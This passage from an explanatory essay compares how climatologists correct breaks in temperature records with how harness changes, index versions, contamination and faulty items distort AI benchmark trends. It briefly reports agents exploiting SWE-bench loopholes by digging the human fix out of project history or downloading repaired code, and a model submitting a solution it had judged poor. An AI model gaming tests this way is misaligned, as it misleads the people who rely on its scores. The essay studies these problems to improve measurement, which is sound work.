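Like Benova, the French method PRODIGE solves for all the corrections in a network together. It cut the trend error at single stations by almost three-quarters. All but one of the 25 entries reduced that error. PMFred, which searched each record for jumps without comparing it with neighbouring stations, more than doubled the error.

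The gains were much smaller for network averages, and seven entries made the average trend worse. Random breaks push some stations up and others down, so averaging removes much of the error before any correction. NOAA's algorithm, which is very good at avoiding false alarms, reduced the remaining error by only about a tenth. Real networks probably have more to gain. Venema and colleagues found that corrections at neighbouring real stations tended to go in the same direction, which they did not in the artificial networks. The uncorrected artificial averages were therefore closer to the truth and harder to improve.

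Methods that found more breaks did not always estimate the trend more accurately. MASH, from the Hungarian weather service, found far more breaks than PRODIGE but had a slightly larger trend error. (MASH's false alarms are hard to compare because it reports breaks separately for each calendar month.) The German version of Alexandersson's test found only one break in eight, yet its trend error was close to that of NOAA's algorithm, which found one in three. Venema and colleagues advise against judging a method by its detection scores alone.

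Errors were also larger further back in time. The average monthly error at a station was about 0.2 °C near 2000 and 0.5 °C around 1900. This is because fewer stations were available in the early years, and because the programs adjust old readings to match the newest ones, so a mistake in the size of a 1960 break shifts every reading before 1960.

Rainfall was harder to correct. The best complete entry reduced the monthly error at single stations from 10.6 to 9.0 mm, but more than half of the entries failed to reduce it. Venema and colleagues suspect that the programs found the breaks well enough but estimated their sizes badly. PRODIGE reduced the error when it applied one correction to the whole year, but increased it to 12.8 mm when it estimated a separate correction for each month.

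The results also depended on who ran the program. The developers of MASH cut the monthly temperature error by 37%, but one first-time user, working on 44 of the 111 stations, raised it by 9%.

### A faulty correction

Climatol, a program by José Guijarro of Spain's weather agency, did well at finding breaks but made the trends too small. The error came from the routine step of subtracting each station's mean before comparing stations, because a station with missing years has no reliable mean.

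Suppose a region warms steadily by 1 °C over a century, and one station has readings only for the second half. Its mean is 0.25 °C higher than a full record would give. Subtracting that mean makes all its readings 0.25 °C too low relative to stations with full records, so the later years look cooler and the region seems to warm more slowly. The remedy is to estimate the missing years from neighbouring stations, recalculate the mean, and repeat until the mean settles. After Venema revealed the answers, Guijarro made Climatol continue for longer before accepting a mean, and also switched to Alexandersson's test for breaks. The trends no longer shrank, and the error for network averages fell from 0.69 to 0.55 °C per century, although that was still no better than leaving the records alone.

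The detection scores did not reveal this fault. In a real record, where nobody knows the true trend, climatologists could have mistaken a flattened trend for a successful correction.

Late entries call for caution because their developers had seen the answers. The late version of ACMANT, a program by Peter Domonkos, reduced the trend error at single stations to 0.23 °C per century, better than any complete blind entry. But Domonkos had optimized it on the test data, and Venema and colleagues could not say how much of the gain would carry over to real records.

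### Small breaks in noisy records

In a later Spanish project called MULTITEST, Guijarro, López and colleagues ran newer versions of the automatic programs on 100 random samples for each test. *Homogenization of monthly series of temperature and precipitation* reports that ACMANT usually had the smallest errors, followed by Climatol, so the improvements since HOME were real. Domonkos developed ACMANT and Guijarro developed Climatol, and both were among the paper's authors, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. But the team inserted the breaks by an automatic random process and ran the programs mostly on their default settings.

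MULTITEST also measured how much the corrections depend on having similar neighbouring stations. Guijarro and colleagues built three sets of temperature stations with the same kinds of breaks but different amounts of local noise.

| Root mean square error (°C) | Neighbours agree closely | Moderately | Poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ACMANT | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Climatol | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
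| NOAA's pairwise algorithm | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| RHtests with quantile adjustment | 0.69 | 0.83 | 2.23 |

ACMANT's error was twice as large in the worst conditions as in the best. The tested version of RHtests, which adjusts cold and warm values by different amounts, nearly tripled the original error when the neighbours were poor.

Alexandersson's formula shows that breaks are harder to detect in noisier series. In a 20-year difference series, a break in the middle needs a T of 6.95 to be significant at the 5% level, which requires a step about 1.5 times the year-to-year noise. The smallest step that would typically qualify is about 0.44 °C if the noise is 0.3 °C, and about 0.88 °C if the noise is 0.6 °C. With break sizes distributed as in HOME, 42% of all breaks would fall below the first limit and 73% below the second.

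Adding stations helps some correction methods more than others. When Guijarro and colleagues increased the network from 10 stations to 80, the errors of ACMANT and Climatol fell by about a third, while the error of NOAA's algorithm fell by only about a tenth.

### Comparing old stations with better ones

Artificial tests depend on assumptions about real breaks, but the United States offers a check on real readings. The corrections to its historical network roughly doubled the country's measured warming over the past century, which made them politically controversial. Partly in response to criticism of the old stations, NOAA began building the US Climate Reference Network in 2001. Each station is in a rural area and has three calibrated thermometers, which take a reading every two seconds, and fans that draw air past them.

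Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization*, compared the two networks from January 2004 to August 2015. They found 651 pairs of old and reference stations within 100 miles of each other. For each pair, they subtracted the reference record from the old one and fitted a trend to the difference, once with the raw readings and once with the corrected ones. Even a perfect correction would leave these trends scattered around zero, because the climate varies somewhat over 100 miles.

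NOAA normally includes the reference stations among the neighbours it uses to correct the old stations. This would have made the test partly circular, so Hausfather and colleagues reran the corrections without them. Two of the four authors, Menne and Williams, had designed the algorithm, but the data and code for the comparison are public.

The corrections moved the old stations' trends much closer to those of the reference stations, especially where the raw trends had differed most. They also reduced the disagreement between pairs of old stations to about the level found between pairs of reference stations. If the algorithm had added random errors, the disagreement would have grown.

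Even after correction, daily highs warmed more slowly at the old stations than at the reference stations. Hausfather and colleagues found this gap in most pairs of stations, and it widened fairly steadily, so a few badly placed stations could not explain it. They suggest the instruments may be responsible, since most of the old stations have no fans. The corrections had made the gap slightly smaller, so they had not exaggerated the warming.

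A major limitation of the comparison is that few changes affected the whole old network between 2004 and 2015, and the raw and corrected national averages were almost the same. The test shows that the algorithm corrects the records of individual stations, but it provides little direct evidence about the large corrections for reading times and electronic thermometers, most of which apply to earlier decades.

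Climatologists can check the corrections further back by using reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by feeding observations into a weather model. Vose, Applequist and colleagues (2012), in *An Intercomparison of Temperature Trends in the U.S. Historical Climatology Network*, compared the corrected US record with six reanalyses for 1979 to 2008, when many stations changed their thermometers. The corrected record showed warming of 0.327 °C per decade, and the reanalyses averaged 0.342 °C. Hausfather and colleagues note that the raw trend was significantly lower. The agreement supports the size of the corrections for those thirty years, but not for the earlier part of the century.

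Sea temperatures are harder to check because the main historical records all draw on the same collection of ship readings. Corals offer separate evidence, since the chemistry of their skeletons varies with the temperature of the water they grew in. *Indian Ocean corals reveal crucial role of World War II bias* reconstructs temperatures in the western Indian Ocean from several corals. The result fits the Met Office's HadSST3, an earlier version of the sea record that Sandford and Rayner updated. The wartime bias accounts for most of the disagreement between the competing records. The corals therefore give the Met Office's corrections some support, but only for one part of one ocean.

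### Breaks that come and go

The tests described so far ran an algorithm once on each dataset, but NOAA reruns its pairwise algorithm on the global land record almost every day, as new readings arrive. *Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records* (O'Neill et al., 2022) analysed 3,689 of these updates from 2011 to 2021 and compared the breaks the algorithm found at stations in 24 European countries. In the current version of the record, 64% of the breaks appeared in fewer than a quarter of the runs, and only 16% in more than three-quarters.

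At Cheb in the Czech Republic, the algorithm found 18 break dates across 1,770 runs. Two appeared in every run. One was a shift of −0.45 °C in April 1955, when the station changed its instruments, and the other was a shift of +0.34 °C in May 2010, which matches nothing in the station's history. Seven others appeared in fewer than 5% of runs. The combined effect on the trend was between −0.8 and −0.5 °C per century in 59% of runs, but in many others it was several tenths of a degree higher or lower.

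O'Neill and colleagues also compared the breaks with the stations' documented histories, which NOAA does not use outside the United States. Only 19% fell within a year of a documented change, and 67% had none within three years. They also describe an earlier finding that the algorithm missed a 2001 move at Valentia Observatory in Ireland, although side-by-side readings had shown that the move made the station read 0.3 °C cooler.

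O'Neill and colleagues say the reasons for the instability are not completely clear. The detection threshold may explain part of it. A small break may only just pass the test, so one new month of data or a different choice of neighbours can push it below the threshold. Because the algorithm splits the record at each break before testing the pieces, losing one break can also change which breaks it finds elsewhere.

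Alexandersson's test has a weakness that could add to the problem. It assumes that the difference between two stations in one month is unrelated to the difference in the next, but differences often persist (autocorrelation). If 30% of each month's departure from the average carries over to the next, the average of a long period has about 1.9 times the variance that the test assumes, so chance fluctuations pass for steps too often. Hausfather and colleagues found significant autocorrelation in more than half of their uncorrected pairs, although uncorrected breaks would produce some of it too. *An Improved Ensemble of Land Surface Air Temperatures Since 1880* proposes two revisions of the pairwise algorithm to allow for autocorrelation.

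The low match with station histories is weaker evidence against the algorithm than it looks. Even in the US network, where NOAA has good histories, about half of the breaks match no documented change. A European weather station may well have moved, or lost a nearby tree, without anyone recording it. But an undocumented break that the algorithm finds one day and not the next is hard to defend, and O'Neill and colleagues are right that one-off tests could not have revealed this problem.

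Anyone who studies a single station should distrust a correction that appears in only a few runs of the algorithm. Such corrections probably affect the average of hundreds of stations less, because the algorithm finds large breaks more consistently and random mistakes partly cancel. O'Neill and colleagues did not examine the effect on long-term trends. They still consider the algorithm useful and recommend that climatologists make more use of station histories.

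### Changes that reach every station

Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, and comparing neighbouring stations can't reveal a change that affects every station at once. Adding more stations from the same network doesn't help.

In one MULTITEST experiment, Guijarro and colleagues added shifts of the same sign, spread over up to a decade, to 40%, 70% or all of the stations in a network. Most methods still worked when 40% of the stations had changed. At 70% or more, methods that compare stations in pairs, including NOAA's, did clearly better than those that build a reference from neighbouring stations. Pairwise methods can use the period when one station has changed and another has not, as in the example of stations A and B.

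In a further experiment, Guijarro and colleagues tested the methods on 40 stations, 36 of which had a positive shift around 1975. Every method treated the shared shift as climate and gave a biased trend. They recommend adding records from outside the network, such as those from stations in a neighbouring country or from a reanalysis.

Some gradual changes can also make the corrections wrong. If most stations in a region are in growing towns, correcting a rural station to agree with them can add urban warming to its record. O'Neill and colleagues cite several studies that show this effect, and suggest correcting rural stations against mostly rural neighbours. The pairwise algorithm can remove urban warming, as it may have done at Reno, but only where enough neighbouring stations are unaffected by it.

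The early sea record has the problem on a larger scale. Around the late nineteenth century, ships moved from wooden buckets to canvas ones. *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations* notes that the documentation is often incomplete or missing, so climatologists can't always look up which ships had changed. Comparing ships that used the same kind of bucket won't reveal a bias they share, but climatologists can also compare the ships' readings with thermometers on shore, whose errors don't come from buckets. In *Global and Regional Discrepancies between Early-Twentieth-Century Coastal Air and Sea Surface Temperature*, Chan, Gebbie and Huybers compared air temperatures at coastal stations with nearby sea surface temperatures, using a model of how heat passes between air and sea, and found that the two disagreed.

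### Publishing many versions

A single corrected record doesn't show the choices behind it, so climatologists often publish many versions, called an ensemble, as the Met Office does with its sea record. Chan, Gebbie and colleagues published another ensemble in *A Dynamically Consistent ENsemble of temperature at the Earth surface since 1850*, with 200 versions of monthly temperatures over land and sea.

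An ensemble lets researchers carry the uncertainty into any later calculation. To find the uncertainty of a trend, they fit it to each of the 200 versions and measure how much the slopes vary. This captures errors that affect many years at once, which ordinary error bars on each year do not.

If a century-long record changed instruments halfway through, and the correction is uncertain by 0.1 °C (one standard deviation), every reading before the change shares the same error. A step of size δ in the middle of a record changes the fitted slope by 1.5δ over the record's length, so the trend is uncertain by 0.15 °C per century. Treating the 0.1 °C as a separate random error in each of the 100 years would give only 0.035 °C per century, less than a quarter as much. In an ensemble, each version of the record has its own value of the correction for the whole first half, so the slopes spread out by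 the right amount.

An ensemble's spread covers only the choices that its makers thought to vary, so different research groups can disagree by more than one group's ensemble suggests. *An Improved Ensemble of Land Surface Air Temperatures Since 1880* reports that NOAA's land record is on average 0.14 °C cooler between 1880 and 1940 than that of Britain's Climatic Research Unit, but only 0.02 °C cooler than that of Berkeley Earth, an American research group. Such gaps can arise because the groups find and correct poorly documented changes in different ways. If all the groups overlook the same change of instrument, their records will agree on the wrong trend.

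## How far do changes of harness and protocol move AI scores?

For as long as a developer offers a model, AI testers can rerun a test on it under a new protocol. The model's capability is the same both times, so the difference between the two scores is the change in the instrument effect plus noise. Climatologists can't make this comparison for a 1941 ship reading, because they can't take it again with a better instrument.

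Random variation between runs limits how small a difference these comparisons can detect. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. Scores from single passes through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the pass chosen. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the setting that makes a model's output least random. If two independent scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard deviation of their difference is about 2.1 points, so a gap of less than about 4 points between single runs may be chance.

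### Epoch AI's new harness for SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI changed its harness, test environments and token limits together in February 2026, so their effects can't be separated using the scores alone. The token limits probably mattered a lot. An earlier set-up, used for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, limited each task to 300,000 tokens, counting everything the model read or wrote in every request. A model rereads the whole conversation at each turn, so the count grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, *n* turns use about 1,000*n*² tokens, and the model reaches 300,000 after 17 turns. Under the new limit of 20 million reread tokens, it could take about 141 turns.

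The new environments could only lower scores, because the old ones contained each project's full history, which might include the human repair. The engineer who built them thought that models at the time were unlikely to exploit this but that future ones might. Epoch AI has since closed this loophole, and scores still rose overall, so the gains from the harness and the token limits must have outweighed any loss.

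Epoch AI's changelog does not name the key models that Epoch retested or give their scores from before and after. On the default graph, Epoch replaced these models' old scores with the new ones and removed the points for all other models. This prevents a false jump on the graph but shortens the record. Anyone who combines an old download of the results with a new one would reintroduce the jump, and would need old and new scores for the same models to measure it.

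Test environments can also change without an announced new version. Each SWE-bench task runs in a virtual computer that testers build from a recipe. Epoch AI points out that the recipes generally don't fix the versions of the supporting software, so computers built from the same recipe at different times may differ. Testers who rebuild the computers for every run could therefore introduce a gradual drift. Epoch AI has published stored copies of the computers for 2,290 tasks, so everyone can use identical ones.

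### Plain harnesses and commercial ones

Changing the harness can greatly change a model's score. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early harness that relied on text retrieval and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A chart that gave GPT-4 the lower score and its successor a score from the better harness would have credited the successor with a tenfold gain that GPT-4 could have made with the same harness.

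In February 2026 METR tested whether its time horizons had a similar problem. It normally uses one of two general-purpose harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the best one. Many people expected Claude Code and Codex to do much better because Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned them to their own models.

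Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed the harness METR compared it with. METR used a bootstrap, redrawing the test results at random many times, with repeats, to see how much the comparison depended on particular runs. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Codex was about one standard error behind, which is well within chance.

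METR then checked whether its token limit had held back the commercial harnesses. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt, and its results in Claude Code were still improving as it approached the limit, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the estimated time horizon. METR's researcher also read the transcripts and found that GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help with no user present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan and submitted a solution it had identified as poor. METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it progresses, while METR's tests run unattended.

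Earlier checks by METR on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement. These results make a large harness effect on the time-horizon series unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, which may use the Codex harness much better than GPT-5 does. METR's researcher doubted that this would more than double the time horizon, but even one doubling equals three or four months of progress at the recent pace. Preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If so, moving the whole series from one harness to the other would raise some models' scores and lower others'.

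The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, found much larger gaps on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS runs every model in Terminus-2, a harness whose only tool is a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the developers' published scores and, for OpenAI's models, with CAIS's own runs in Codex.

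| SWE-Bench Pro score (%) | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | – | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | – | 53.4 |

Which company is ahead depends on the harness. On the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points, but in Terminus-2 it trails by 6.2. Moving from Terminus-2 to Codex adds 4.2 points for GPT-5.4, 12.4 for the mini version and 14.7 for nano. Converting Terminus-2 scores to the Codex scale by adding the average gain of 10.4 points would therefore overstate GPT-5.4's score by 6.2 points and understate nano's by 4.3.

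The choice of harness can also change the trend. CAIS puts the gap between Codex and Terminus-2 at 25 points for GPT-5 but only 4 for the newer GPT-5.4. A chart of Terminus-2 scores would therefore show about 21 points more progress between the two models than a chart of Codex scores, and a single offset can't remove this difference.

GPT-5 thus did far better in Codex than in Terminus-2, but no better than in METR's Triframe. The two comparisons used different tasks, which may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that Terminus-2 is unusually bare, while Triframe is elaborate. A harness's effect depends on which harness it is compared with, so there is no single figure for "the Codex effect".

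Plain harnesses have loopholes as well. CAIS found agents searching a project's stored history for the human fix or downloading the repaired code from the internet. It hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that other testers' copies of the benchmark might still allow both. In a trend line that mixes patched and unpatched runs, models that had found the loopholes would have an advantage.

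### Time limits, hardware and graders

An agent can fail a task because it runs out of time or its computer runs out of memory. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, addressed this in version 4.0. Its developers ran the tasks with far more computing resources than they needed and used the results to choose settings that would not affect scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the newest models rarely or never reach. Timeouts and errors are less common than in version 3.0, but the announcement gives no figure for how much the old limits lowered scores.

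Tight time limits would affect some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its Terminal-Bench run, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time even under the new settings. Its running time also varied widely. A shorter limit would therefore lower Sonnet 5's score more than a faster model's, and the size of the drop could depend on how quickly the developer's servers responded that day. For comparison, CAIS gave each agent 100 minutes per task on SWE-Bench Pro, with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory.

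The same update removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Two of the removed tasks were so easy that every current model solved them every time, so dropping them lowers scores slightly. Two others had caused models to refuse, so dropping them raises the scores of the models that refused. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate how each update affects earlier results. A change in the first digit means that testers must run the models again, a change in the second means that they only need to regrade the stored answers, and a change in the third means that the old scores still hold. Climatologists often lack a comparable record of changes to their weather stations.

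Changes to grading rules move scores by smaller amounts. In August 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three tests in its Intelligence Index and updated a fourth test. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. Snorkel AI (2026) replaced the single AI judge on its coding benchmark with a panel of two from different companies, and scores fell by around 4% on average. In September, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for checking answers on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 60 seconds to 300, because correct but slow code had been failing.

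When Artificial Analysis revised its test of factual knowledge in October, scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median change was only 0.6 points. A minority of models must have lost far more than the rest, which the average alone would not show.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

Changing the tasks can matter more than any of these adjustments. Many of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench have vague instructions or tests that reject correct solutions. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks and discarded 68.3% of those. With the Agentless harness, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. A chart that switched from one benchmark to the other in August 2024 would have shown the model's ability doubling, though neither the model nor the harness had changed.

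Part of the rise could have come from easier tasks. An experienced engineer would need less than an hour for more than 9 in 10 of the verified tasks, compared with about 8 in 10 of the original ones. OpenAI therefore compared scores within each band of difficulty and found that they rose there too, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contain the most tasks. This is consistent with the removal of tasks that no model could pass.

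The size of this break depends on the model. If a model solves a share *a* of the sound tasks and a share *b* of the discarded ones, its score on the original set is

0.317*a* + 0.683*b*,

so removing the discarded tasks raises the score by 0.683(*a* − *b*). With *a* at 33.2% and an original score of 16%, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the discarded tasks, and the rise is 17 points. This is only approximate, because OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could and so made the verified set harder than a random sample of the sound tasks.

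A weak model that solves 3% of the sound tasks and none of the others would gain only 2 points, while a strong one that solves 80% of the sound tasks and 20% of the others would gain 41. Adding GPT-4o's 17 points to every old score would raise the weak model's score far too much and the strong one's far too little, so the joined curve would have the wrong slope on both sides.

A similar break is under way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends switching to SWE-bench Pro because contamination has made SWE-bench Verified scores unreliable.

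### A composite index with nine versions in one year

A composite index such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages several tests, so its tests, weights and graders can all change. The Artificial Analysis index went through nine versions between January and November 2026, and several models received scores under more than one version.

| Intelligence Index score | v4.0 (June) | v4.1 (July–August) | v4.3 (September) | v5.0 (October) |
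|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 50 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63 | 51 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 47 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 42 or more | 32 |

Claude Fable 5's score fell 15 points in about three months, although the model itself did not change. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the model's launch score on 9 June. A chart that combined that score with GPT-6 Astra's September score would make the best models appear to get 12 points worse. On the September version, which covers both models, Astra is 3 points ahead.

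From v4.1 to v4.3, all three leading models with both scores fell by 10 to 12 points, so a single offset would correct most of that break for leading models. But in the step to v5.0, GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), lost at least 10. Astra's lead over GLM-5.3 grew from at most 11 points to 25, although neither model had changed.

Most of this new gap comes from changes to the tests in the index. New or revised tests make up 65% of v5.0. One of them, Terminal-Bench-Science, has a weight of 15%. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra scored 63% on it and that no model with downloadable weights scored more than 13%, so this test gives Astra at least 7.5 index points more than GLM-5.3. Another test, of research-level physics, now omits the 30 of its 70 questions that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Astra solved 72%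 of the remaining 40. If it also solved the 30 omitted questions, it would score 84% on the full set.

The size of the shift also depends on the effort setting, which in many models controls how long they reason before answering. On v5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gap between the two settings grew from 20 points on v4.3 to 29 on v5.0, so the effect of the version change differed by 9 points depending on the setting. A chart has to hold the effort setting constant as well as the version.

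The timing of these changes was related to AI progress. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out, then brought some forward because the frontier was moving so quickly. METR switched to longer tasks at a similar moment.

Artificial Analysis avoids a visible break by publishing only scores from the current version, as it did after changing its graders in August. This keeps its leaderboard consistent on any given day, but old scores disappear. The newsletter writer datamager had to recover earlier leaderboards from the Internet Archive to build a longer series. Sebastian Raschka, who runs an online gallery of model designs, stores scores from v4.3.2 and v5.0 in separate fields and records the date he copied them. On 2 November, six days after v5.0 came out, 87 of the models in his gallery had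 a page on the Artificial Analysis site, but only 15 had a v5.0 score.

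## How far do contamination and faulty test items bend a trend?

Testers can measure the effect of a new harness by rerunning an old model, but they can't measure contamination this way, because the model has already learned from the leaked items. They have to estimate how it would have scored if it had never seen them. Faulty items are easier to study because anyone can inspect a task, but they often lower scores while contamination raises them, so the two errors can offset each other.

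### Two errors with opposite signs

Contamination tends to grow with time because, after a benchmark is released, people quote its questions on web pages, publish solutions and generate practice material from it, and each new model trains on a later copy of the web. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search for benchmark questions in three large bodies of training text. In a collection that ends in 2022, 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science test, were contaminated. Compared with a collection ending in 2020, the rate was about 18 times as high for ARC-Challenge but only about twice as high for MMLU.

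The growth isn't steady, however. A single web crawl from January 2025 had fewer contaminated items than the 2022 collection for most benchmarks, probably because the 2022 collection is larger and picks high-quality pages from a decade of crawls. Exposure therefore depends on the developer's choice of text as well as on the date. It also depends on filtering. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes deleting every training document that overlapped too closely with any of its 18 benchmarks. The filter looks for matching runs of eight tokens, so it misses paraphrased or translated questions.

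Faulty items can lower scores by rejecting correct answers. This hardly affects a weak model, which would have failed most of those tasks anyway, but it costs a strong model many points. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the sound tasks on its own, a share *f* of all tasks reject correct solutions, and the model has memorised the accepted answers to a share *c* of all tasks, sound and faulty alike. Its score is

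(1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)*a* + *c*.

The table takes *f* as 16% and follows four successive models.

| % | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success on sound tasks | 40 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Share of tasks memorised | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Score with faulty tasks only | 33.6 | 50.4 | 67.2 | 79.8 |
| Score with faulty tasks and memorisation | 33.6 | 52.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |

True success rises by 55 points. Faulty tasks alone would cut the measured rise to 46 points, but memorisation brings it back up to 50, so the chart looks about right even though both errors are large.

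The flattening is worst near the top, especially for forecasters who work with odds (successes divided by failures) instead of percentages. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on the sound tasks more than doubles its odds of success, from 9 to 19. With 16% of tasks faulty and nothing memorised, its score moves from 75.6% to 79.8%, and its odds rise by only about a quarter.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

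Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI, which had created the set, audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. Its model o3 had not solved these tasks consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

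The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that weren't in the problem report. One task from the code-checking tool Pylint passes only if the solution contains a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three, so models often fixed the bug they had been given and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

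These roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the set, and the true figure may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI gives a much lower estimate of 5 to 10%, which comes from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). Brand and Denain reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading agents all failed, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave 6% of the set, and extending it to tasks that only one or two agents solved gave 10%. Both audits concentrated on tasks that models failed, and faulty tasks make up a growing share of those tasks as models improve. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the record is already 80.9%.

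GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, some of them from memory. One, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then tested directly whether models had memorised solutions. For each task in the set, it gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests, and 15 turns to get the same information out of three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge model rated how much each had recalled, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's ID alone.

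This proves exposure, but OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model had memorised, so we can't tell from the test how much memorisation raised scores. The 31 solved tasks, worth 6.2 points, give a rough upper limit. The whole six-month rise was 6.0 points, or 30 tasks, so memorisation could explain nearly all of the recent progress on the benchmark, or very little of it if the earlier record holders had solved the same tasks. OpenAI concluded that improvements increasingly reflected exposure during training, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

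### SWE-bench Pro had faults too

When Scale AI launched SWE-bench Pro, most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best score on the new benchmark was GPT-5's 23.3%. OpenAI's memory test found fewer and milder cases of contamination on Pro than on Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. Eight months after the launch, the best score on Pro was 80.3%.

Much of that rise may come from the testing protocol. Scale AI's launch figure came from a plain harness, SWE-Agent, while developers usually report results from their own set-ups. When the software vendor Morph checked Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2026, the top score was 61.5%, while developers' figures had reached 89.9%. The rise since launch on Scale AI's leaderboard was therefore about 38 points rather than 57. This comparison is also imperfect, because the three leading entries used a different harness,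 mini-swe-agent.

The grading was also unreliable. In May 2026 the company Datacurve introduced a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and reported that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8% of wrong solutions and rejected 25% of correct ones. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran 10 model configurations three times on each task, and had an AI judge decide whether each solution worked. VentureBeat gives these rates as 8.5% and 24% for SWE-bench Pro, against 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an obvious interest in the result, and the AI judge may have made mistakes.

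Taken at face value, these rates turn a true success rate *a* into a score of

0.76*a* + 0.085(1 − *a*) = 0.085 + 0.675*a*.

A true gain of 10 points would appear as 6.75, so the curve would lose about a third of its slope. Scores below about 26% would be too high and scores above it too low. Even a perfect model would score only 76%, because the tests would reject 24% of its correct solutions. Yet the best models soon passed 80%, so these error rates can't have applied to them. The 24% may be off because it came from only 30 tasks. If each task's tests either always or never reject correct solutions, its standard error is about 8 points. Newer models may also have become better at writing the exact code the tests expect, either because they had seen leaked solutions or because they knew the projects well.

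OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of five engineers per task counted 249 (34.1%). Both groups found overly strict tests, vague or misleading instructions, and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose the last of these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

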